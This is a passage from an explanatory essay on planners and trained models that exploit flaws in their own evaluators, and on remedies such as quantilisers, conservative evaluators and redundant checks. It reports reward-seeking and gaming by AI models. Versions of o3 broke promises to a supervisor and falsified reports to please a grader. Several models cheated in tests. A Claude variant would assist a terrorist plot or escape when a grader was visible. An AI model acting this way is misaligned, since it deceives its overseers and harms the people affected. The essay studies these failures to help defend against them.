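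The critic thought this would hold only for a fairly dull agent that repeats what has worked before. A clever agent could invent Liemonds, just as Nikola Tesla could invent a new kind of motor without having seen one. The critic also doubted that training would remove the habit of trying strange tricks. Suppose the agent finds a new flaw in the value network every 100 training steps and the designers take 50 steps to correct it. For those 50 steps, training rewards the habit. The correction stops the rewards but changes only the value network, so nothing penalises the habit before the agent finds the next flaw. The defender answered that training would reward the habit of making real diamonds the whole time, and that this habit would gradually win out.

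They did agree about one kind of agent. It chooses each possible future h with probability proportional to

exp(U(h)/T),

where U is its utility function and T is a small number. With T = 0.01, a future that scores 1.0 is about 22,000 times as likely as one that scores 0.9. Both thought that such an agent would need a utility function without exploitable errors. The defender considered it a bad way to build a planner, and the critic thought that it might turn out to be quite practical.

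They still disagreed about agents with a trained action network. The critic imagined a value network that slightly overrates blue diamonds, and an action network that learns from these ratings and comes to favor blue. If someone later leaves a bucket of blue paint in the room, the agent may paint its diamonds. The defender held that an action network responds to whatever led to reward in the past, and painting never did. The outcome probably depends on whether training teaches the network a few useful actions or a general preference for blue things.

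### Faults the agent disowns and outcomes it endorses

Some of this disagreement concerns two different problems. The critic described an agent that wants a million dollars. It could alter its own mind to believe it had the money, but it would rate this plan badly if it foresaw that it would not have the money. It could also print counterfeit notes. If its value function counts those as money, the agent will be satisfied, and only its designers will object.

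W belongs to neither group, because the agent's evaluation contradicts itself:

| Outcome | Score of the predicted outcome in detail | Score of an honest outline | Value the designers intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falsely believes that it is rich | Low | Low | Low |
| The bus fleet parks in a pattern that triggers a memory fault | Very high | Low | Low |
| The agent fills warehouses with Liemonds | High | High | Low |

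Turner's argument about reflection helps with the second row but not the third, because the agent can still approve the Liemond plan however long it examines it. Byrnes's objection is about the third row. To correct this mistake, the agent needs information from its designers and has to care about what they meant.

The critic compared the third row to a human case. Someone who cares about saving lives might decide to help people freeze their heads, so that a future computer could run their minds in a pleasant simulation. This is a bizarre exploit when judged by what evolution selected for, since the uploaded people would have no genes. But the person who chose it wouldn't feel tricked, and might say they had understood their own values better.

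The second row also partly answers Shah's question about what an error could mean. The agent can tell that something is wrong without hearing it from the designers, because its own function gives the same events two incompatible scores. But the contradiction alone doesn't show which score to trust. Someone might find uploading repellent in outline but attractive after thinking through the details, and the detailed judgement could be the better one. In the case of W, knowledge about memory chips settles which score is right.

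### Does training produce evaluation-child?

Turner suggested making an agent value diamonds by taking a model that had already learned about the world and rewarding it for collecting them. This assumes that the agent will come to care about diamonds and not about whatever hands out the rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption on OpenAI language models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

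A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to help its users behave identically when the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell these apart, researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what the models believed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes training two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. Each copy was trained on two sets of roughly 4,600 documents each, one about the grader's preferences and one about the users'.

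They then counted how often each copy used the first style. If f is that style, the gap is

(rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences. The documents had to describe these as conflicting with others' preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's often assumed that everyone else shared them. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise a test.

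To check the method, they trained one model to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. The model's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 afterwards.

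The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which taught it to solve problems and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, grew as training went on. The corresponding gaps changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either group against a fictional European law. Training therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

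A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
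|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so learning this didn't make it less honest. It did keep its promise after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

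This is good evidence that rewarding a model for solving problems can produce something like evaluation-child. It supports Turner's view that there are two distinct motives, since the difference between them was measurable. It also supports Shah's point that the hard part is getting training to produce the right motive, and it counts against any hope that rewarding good results will reliably produce it.

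The documents described what the grader rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 searched for inputs that would fool it. The experiment also doesn't establish why o3 sought the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. And the grader was a program outside the model, whereas the planner's H is part of the agent. The experiment therefore resembles evaluation-child's concern with its mother's opinion, and is little evidence about whether an agent would try to deceive its own judgement.

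o3 is also an old model by now, and these versions of it were never released. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10 per cent. The low rates are encouraging, but a model that cares about the task and a model that expects graders to punish cheating could both achieve them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, takes the pessimistic view that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

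### How an interest in graders could spread

Turner may be right that rewards only strengthen the habits that led to them, and evaluation-child could still be a common result. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it gives the change in the average level of a trait z as

Cov(w, z) / (average of w),

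where w is fitness, or in this case reward. Suppose that half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, that those answers earn 0.6 on average, and that the others earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if training copies answers in proportion to their reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. Nobody has to reward the thinking itself.

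In a small simulation with a common training method, the equation closely predicted how such a trait would change. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with reward and fell when it was negatively correlated, although the reward never depended on it directly. A trait that appeared in none of the possible answers didn't change.

*Physics of RL* (2026) examines when training should favour thinking about reward over habits that earn reward without such thought. In its simplified mathematical model, more varied tasks favour thinking about reward, because working out what the grader wants can help on every kind of task, while a specialised trick helps on only one. With 1,000 training attempts spread over 100 kinds of task, a specialised trick gets about 10 chances to earn a reward, while thinking about the grader could help on all 1,000.

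The less often a model thinks about reward at the start of training, the more varied the training must be before this way of thinking takes over. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. This prediction comes from a toy model, but it fits the trend in o3, and it suggests that adding more kinds of task won't by itself produce value-child.

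The motive may also be active only in some situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. It refused as reliably as the normal version when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, or when someone urged it to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

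This is close to Turner's picture of values as influences that act in particular situations. In Turner's example, a kind man becomes violent whenever he enters a certain holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse. The corresponding test for a model like Qi's would start when the model sees no grader. The tester would tell the model how it behaves when it sees one, then let it choose whether to work under a grader.

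## Search methods that keep away from exploit states

Training may not give an agent a reason to avoid exploits, so designers might prefer a search that rarely returns them, regardless of the agent's goals. They can change which plans the search considers, how it chooses among them, how it scores them, or how the machine computes the scores.

### Drawing plans from a realistic generator

The defender in the argument about Liemonds suggested a thought experiment with a face classifier, a network that scores how much an image looks like a face. Some meaningless patterns of pixels get extremely high scores, and a search over all possible images would probably find one. Suppose instead that the images come from a *generative model* of faces, which turns a list of random numbers into a natural-looking picture. The defender bet that if you drew 10,000 of these pictures and kept the five with the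 highest scores, those five would still show faces. The classifier is still easy to fool, but the generator hardly ever produces an image that fools it.

The critic agreed and considered how much filtering this allows. Suppose one in every 2ⁿ lists of random numbers makes the generator produce a fooling image. Filtering is then fairly safe as long as it uses clearly fewer than n bits of selection. If n is 20, a sample of 10,000 images (about 13 bits) has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fooling image, and a sample of a million has a 61 per cent chance.

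These figures hold only if the scores don't influence what the generator produces. The critic expected a generator rewarded for high scores to learn to make fooling images. A search that keeps adjusting the random numbers to raise the score can cause the same problem, as in the example of the 30 switches.

The bus planner's designers could train a generator on timetables from real cities. If the generator proposes the spiral once in a trillion timetables, a search of a million has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. But the generator will also rarely propose a good timetable that is unlike anything a city has tried.

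It also doesn't protect against exploits that look realistic, such as tricks a language model learned in training for fooling tests. Staying near realistic behaviour isn't always enough either, as Bakshi and Bose's drawer task showed.

Designers can also forbid unfamiliar candidates outright. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes a search for wing shapes that uses a model trained on a fixed set of designs. The optimiser may not choose a shape whose distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data exceeds a fixed limit. This check takes little computation, but it rules out good unfamiliar shapes along with bad ones, and the model's predictions can still be wrong for shapes close to the data.

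### Choosing at random among the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different selection rule. A *quantiliser* ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. If the base gives action a the probability γ(a), the quantiliser takes it with probability

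Q(a) = γ(a)/q

when a is in the top fraction, and never takes it otherwise. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.)

Now let c(a) be any harm from action a that the utility function overlooks, where c(a) is zero or positive. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of q = 0.01, where the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is or why the utility function misses it.

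In the stopping example's mix of plans, one in a million is an exploit worth −100, and the honest plans' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Exploits then cause an average loss of 0.0001 per decision for the base. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's average loss from exploits is at most 0.01, because it picks one at most once in 10,000 decisions. The rest of the time it picks from the best 1 per cent of honest plans, which are worth about 0.995 on average, so its expected value is about 0.985. Whether the exploit scores 2 or 999,999,999 makes no difference, because the quantiliser uses only the ranking.

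The best q in this example is about 0.014, which gives an expected value of 0.986. The planner in the earlier example got the same value by stopping at the first plan worth more than 0.986. The two methods are equivalent, because accepting the first random plan above a threshold amounts to choosing at random among all the plans above it. Finding such a plan takes about 1/q draws, so a quantiliser with a very small q would be slow to run this way.

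The discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests an even simpler approximation, which is to take the best of N samples. This never makes an action more than N times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so N = 100 gives the same bound as q = 0.01. The value is slightly lower, since the best of 100 honest plans averages 0.990, compared with 0.995 for the quantilizer.

The same discussion describes Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of the work. According to the theorem, designers who know only that the base has a limited expected harm can't do better than a quantiliser. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base, the bound would fail if all the hidden harm lay in that action. So no action a may have a probability above γ(a)/q, where γ(a) is its probability in the base, and the best method gives that maximum to the highest-ranked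 actions.

### Where quantilisers fail

The bound on a quantiliser's risk depends on how safe its base distribution is. If one in 1,000 plans drawn from the base is a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may choose a disaster up to one time in ten. Turner objected that nobody has said which base and threshold to use, and asked whether a suitable threshold exists when the base treats all plans as equally likely.

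In that case, probably no threshold works. Suppose that one plan in a trillion would make a lot of diamonds and one in a billion is an exploit that scores higher. If q is one in a billion, the quantiliser chooses only exploits. If q is one in a million, exploits make up 0.1 per cent of the top fraction, but nearly all the other plans in it are useless. A threshold works only if good plans are much more common than exploits in the base. This may be true of plans that people would make, at least for tasks people can already do fairly well, but a quantiliser based on those plans can't go far beyond human ability. With q = 0.01, it adds less than 7 bits of selection.

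How small q should be also depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this point about any selector that keeps an ever smaller top fraction.

Ranking by expected utility creates a further problem for Chantiel's planner, because any plan with more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in W outranks every honest plan. If 1 per cent of ordinary plans carry such a risk, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses only among those plans. The bound still keeps the danger low, but the ranking no longer depends much on how good the bus services would be.

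MIRI acknowledges that quantilisation has trouble in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose a planner quantilises 20 yes-or-no decisions separately, each with q = 0.5 and a base distribution that treats both answers as equally likely. Each answer becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of 20 can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the pattern. Quantilising the whole sequence at once brings the factor back to 2, but the planner then has to compare whole sequences. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, but assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which rules out harm from a pattern.

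The bound is a problem for ordinary actions because it counts only harm. Suppose half of these actions do 1,000 units of good that the utility function ignores, and half do 1,000 units of harm. The good and harm cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the guarantee holds. In its model, an action's true value is its stated reward plus a hidden reward that the designers left out. If the hidden reward can only lower the value, and lowers it by at most k on average in human demonstrations, a quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected stated reward minus k/q. If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily large in either direction, the quantiliser has no guarantee, and imitating the demonstrations is the safest choice.

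Carey also tested quantilisers on three tasks with misleading rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right, though the goal was to drive to a finish line. Another rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, though the goal was to hop. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On each task, an agent trained to maximise the stated reward scored highly on it but did badly by the true standard.

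The quantilisers did better than that agent on all three tasks. However, only the robot with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, and the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. The poor pinball result may be due to a lack of data, since Carey had 380 recorded games and the top 1 per cent of those is about four.

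### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar inputs

Designers can make a learned evaluator more pessimistic about inputs unlike its training data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to problems such as designing proteins or robot bodies, where the designer has a fixed set of measured examples and can't test new ones during the search.

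Their method runs the search during training to find out where the evaluator is too optimistic. It takes a known design x₀ with measured value y and changes it in 50 small steps, each of which raises the current evaluator's score f. Call the result x*. Training then reduces the average of

½(f(x₀) − y)² + α × (f(x*) − f(x₀)).

The first term fits the evaluator to the data. The second lowers the score of the design the search found, and raises the score of the known design so that the evaluator doesn't score everything too low. The evaluator still overestimates designs if α is too small, and the search never leaves the known designs if α is too large, so the method adjusts α automatically to keep the average gap between the two scores below a fixed limit.

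After training, the search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, as it did during training, so it should stay where training has lowered the scores. A longer search might leave that region, although Trabucco and colleagues found that the results changed little with the number of steps. The method was the best on four of seven tasks and scored 1.16 times as high overall as the best earlier method. Most of its extra computation comes from running a search during every training step.

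Conservative models are now a standard baseline. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares its method with nine existing ones, including conservative models. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists alternatives that learn to rank designs instead of predicting their values, generate designs directly from a desired score, or learn from the paths of earlier searches.

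A cheaper approach leaves the evaluator alone and subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar inputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. It predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so the size of its error can serve as the penalty:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error.

Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the reward. The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

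| Problems | Reward alone, best number of answers | Reward alone, 512 answers | Reward minus penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three collections, but on the two harder ones the planner did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. The planner chose fewer right answers when the penalty used the networks that predicted the reward model's activity most accurately, apparently because those networks had also become good at predicting its activity on unusual cases.

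The penalty measures how familiar an answer is, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. In one example, it rejected a wrong answer that the reward model had ranked near the top, probably because the answer ignored the required format. It might also reject a right answer in an unusual format or accept a wrong one in the usual format.

A penalty also has to be large enough to change the ranking. Subtracting 0.3 from the spiral's score of 999,999,999 still leaves it in first place. If the planner first caps all scores at 1, the spiral gets 0.7 after the penalty and ranks below the hospital routes at 0.91. This works only if the network detects the spiral as unfamiliar, and it might not, because most of the city is in an ordinary state.

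### Pessimism that doesn't depend on the number of answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, keep the reward as it is but limit how strongly the search can act on it. Their algorithm draws N answers and gives each one the weight

w = max(0, (reward − λ)/β),

where β is a setting and the algorithm chooses λ so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through a list of answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

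Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.005. Then λ is 0.9, and the largest possible weight is (1 − 0.9)/0.005 = 20. No answer becomes more than about 20 times as likely as it was under the generator, whether N is 1,000 or a million. An exploit that the generator produces once in a million answers is returned about once in 50,000 searches. Best-of-n has no such limit, because drawing more answers also makes the selection stricter.

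Huang and colleagues proved that this difference matters in the worst case. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model on the generator's answers. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can fall short of a good policy by about ε^(2/3), ignoring constants, while their method falls short by about ε if the generator produces good answers often enough. For ε = 0.001, the shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001. No method can avoid a shortfall of about ε in the worst case, and this minimum is larger if the generator rarely produces good answers.

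The measured gains were less dramatic. For one language model, Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of questions with four reward models, using 8,192 answers per question. Their method did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with taking a single answer, while their method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest, best-of-n did slightly better. They used the best β for each comparison, which favours their method, because a designer would normally have to choose β without knowing the right answers.

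*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this approach as too conservative, because it penalises any departure from the generator's usual output, even where the reward model is reliable. The criticism is fair, but the limit also applies to exploits that look familiar, which a penalty for unfamiliarity would miss.

### Building the evaluator more than once

Nesov's suggested measures reduce the faults themselves, and each suits a different cause. Redundant hardware catches random failures. Running copies of a program with different memory layouts catches faults that depend on where the program stores its data. The program can also keep known values in memory and check whether they have changed.

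Giving copies of the evaluator different memory layouts should help against rowhammer, because a world description that flips an important bit in one copy would usually flip something else, or nothing, in another. If two evaluators each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a trillion. The planner should use the lower of the two scores, because averaging an exploited evaluator's 999,999,999 with the other's 0.02 still gives about 500 million.

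This doubles the computation needed for scoring, which seems worthwhile for a millionfold improvement. But the improvement quickly disappears if the evaluators share any faults, for example because they use the same type of memory chip or the same mistaken formula.

| Share of each evaluator's faults that also affect the other | Inputs that fool both | Risk in a search of a million plans | Risk in a search of a billion plans |
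|---|---|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | over 99.9% |
| All | 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.9% |

If one fault in 100 is shared, inputs that fool both evaluators are about 10,000 times as common as they would be if the faults were independent. The same inputs would also fool a third evaluator that has the shared fault. Two learned evaluators may share even more faults, since networks trained on the same data tend to have missed the same examples in training.

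Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification, can remove a shared programming error. But the proof normally holds only if memory keeps what the program stores. Rowhammer violates that condition, so a fully verified planner could still score W at 999,999,999.

### Rechecking only the winner

A second evaluator can be more useful if the search doesn't use its scores. Suppose the planner searches with one evaluator and then checks only the winning plan with another. If the winner is an exploit, the search selected it because the first evaluator overrated it, not because the second would. The second evaluator therefore has only its usual one-in-a-million chance of misjudging that plan, however many plans the search compared.

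If the plan fails the check, the planner has to give up or try again. A natural way to retry is to go down the list of high-scoring plans until one passes. In a search of a trillion plans, about a million exploit errors in the first evaluator, and these rank above all the plans that don't. The second evaluator would have to reject all million before the planner reached a plan that doesn't exploit the first, and there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

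| Use of the second evaluator | Risk in a search of a million plans | Risk in a search of a trillion plans |
|---|---|---|
| Score every plan and use the lower score | 0.0001% | 63% |
| Check the winner and give up if it fails | 0.00006% | 0.0001% |
| Check plans in order until one passes | 0.0001% | 63% |

Checking plans until one passes is as risky as scoring every plan with both evaluators, because the search then selects partly for passing the check. Giving up after the first failed check is much safer, but it leaves the planner without a plan after 63 per cent of the million-plan searches and almost all of the trillion-plan searches. A few retries are a reasonable compromise when exploits are rare, since each adds at most about a one-in-a-million risk.

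Retries do more damage when the checker is less reliable. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and a checker passes every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. With a single attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about 1 per cent. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the accepted answer will be wrong about 91 per cent of the time. The same thing can happen more slowly if developers adjust a planner every time it fails the check and release the first version that passes.

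*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes a statistical check for learned evaluators. The check uses the evaluator's errors on measured examples to set a cautious lower estimate for each proposed design, and accepts the design only if that estimate meets the target. It gives more weight to the examples that best represent the proposed designs.

The paper's artificial test shows why it is useful to check unfamiliar candidates individually instead of rejecting them all. The training data stop at x = 1.5, where the true value is about 1.4. The true value rises to about 1.7 near x = 1.85, then falls to about 0.4 near x = 2.58. The evaluator overestimates the value in much of this region, so accepting every candidate it scores highly would be a mistake, but never going past 1.5 would miss the higher values near 1.85. The test allows a 10 per cent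 error rate, which could be too high for a planner that picks the highest-scoring of 300 candidates, because the few errors may well be among the top scores.

### When the designers specified the wrong thing

All of this assumes that S is worth maximising. Suppose the designers of the bus planner forgot about wheelchair users, so S gives 0.95 to a timetable that uses only buses with steps. H also returns 0.95, and the machine has no fault. A second implementation returns the same score, and a proof of correctness confirms that the program computes what the designers wrote down.

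Methods that stay close to human behaviour can still help, because they don't depend on why a plan is overrated. If human planners would produce such a timetable once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 produces one at most 1 per cent of the time. Carey's tasks were tests of this kind, since the computer calculated each misleading reward correctly.

| Remedy | Fault in H | Error in S |
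|---|---|---|
| Realistic generator | Helps if realistic plans rarely trigger the fault | Helps if realistic plans rarely exploit the error |
| Quantiliser | Limits expected harm to 1/q times the base's | Same limit |
| Penalty for unfamiliar inputs | Helps where a learned evaluator lacks data | Helps only if the harmful plans look unfamiliar |
| Second implementation of S | Helps unless both share the fault | No help |
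| Formal verification | Removes programming errors, but usually not hardware faults | No help |
| Person who checks the winner | Helps if the person can recognise a bad plan | Helps if the person notices what S leaves out |

Staying close to human behaviour doesn't prevent mistakes that people commonly make. If one human timetable in 50 ignored wheelchair users, and ignoring them raised the score, those timetables could make up the entire top 1 per cent. The quantiliser would then choose one of them every time without exceeding its bound.
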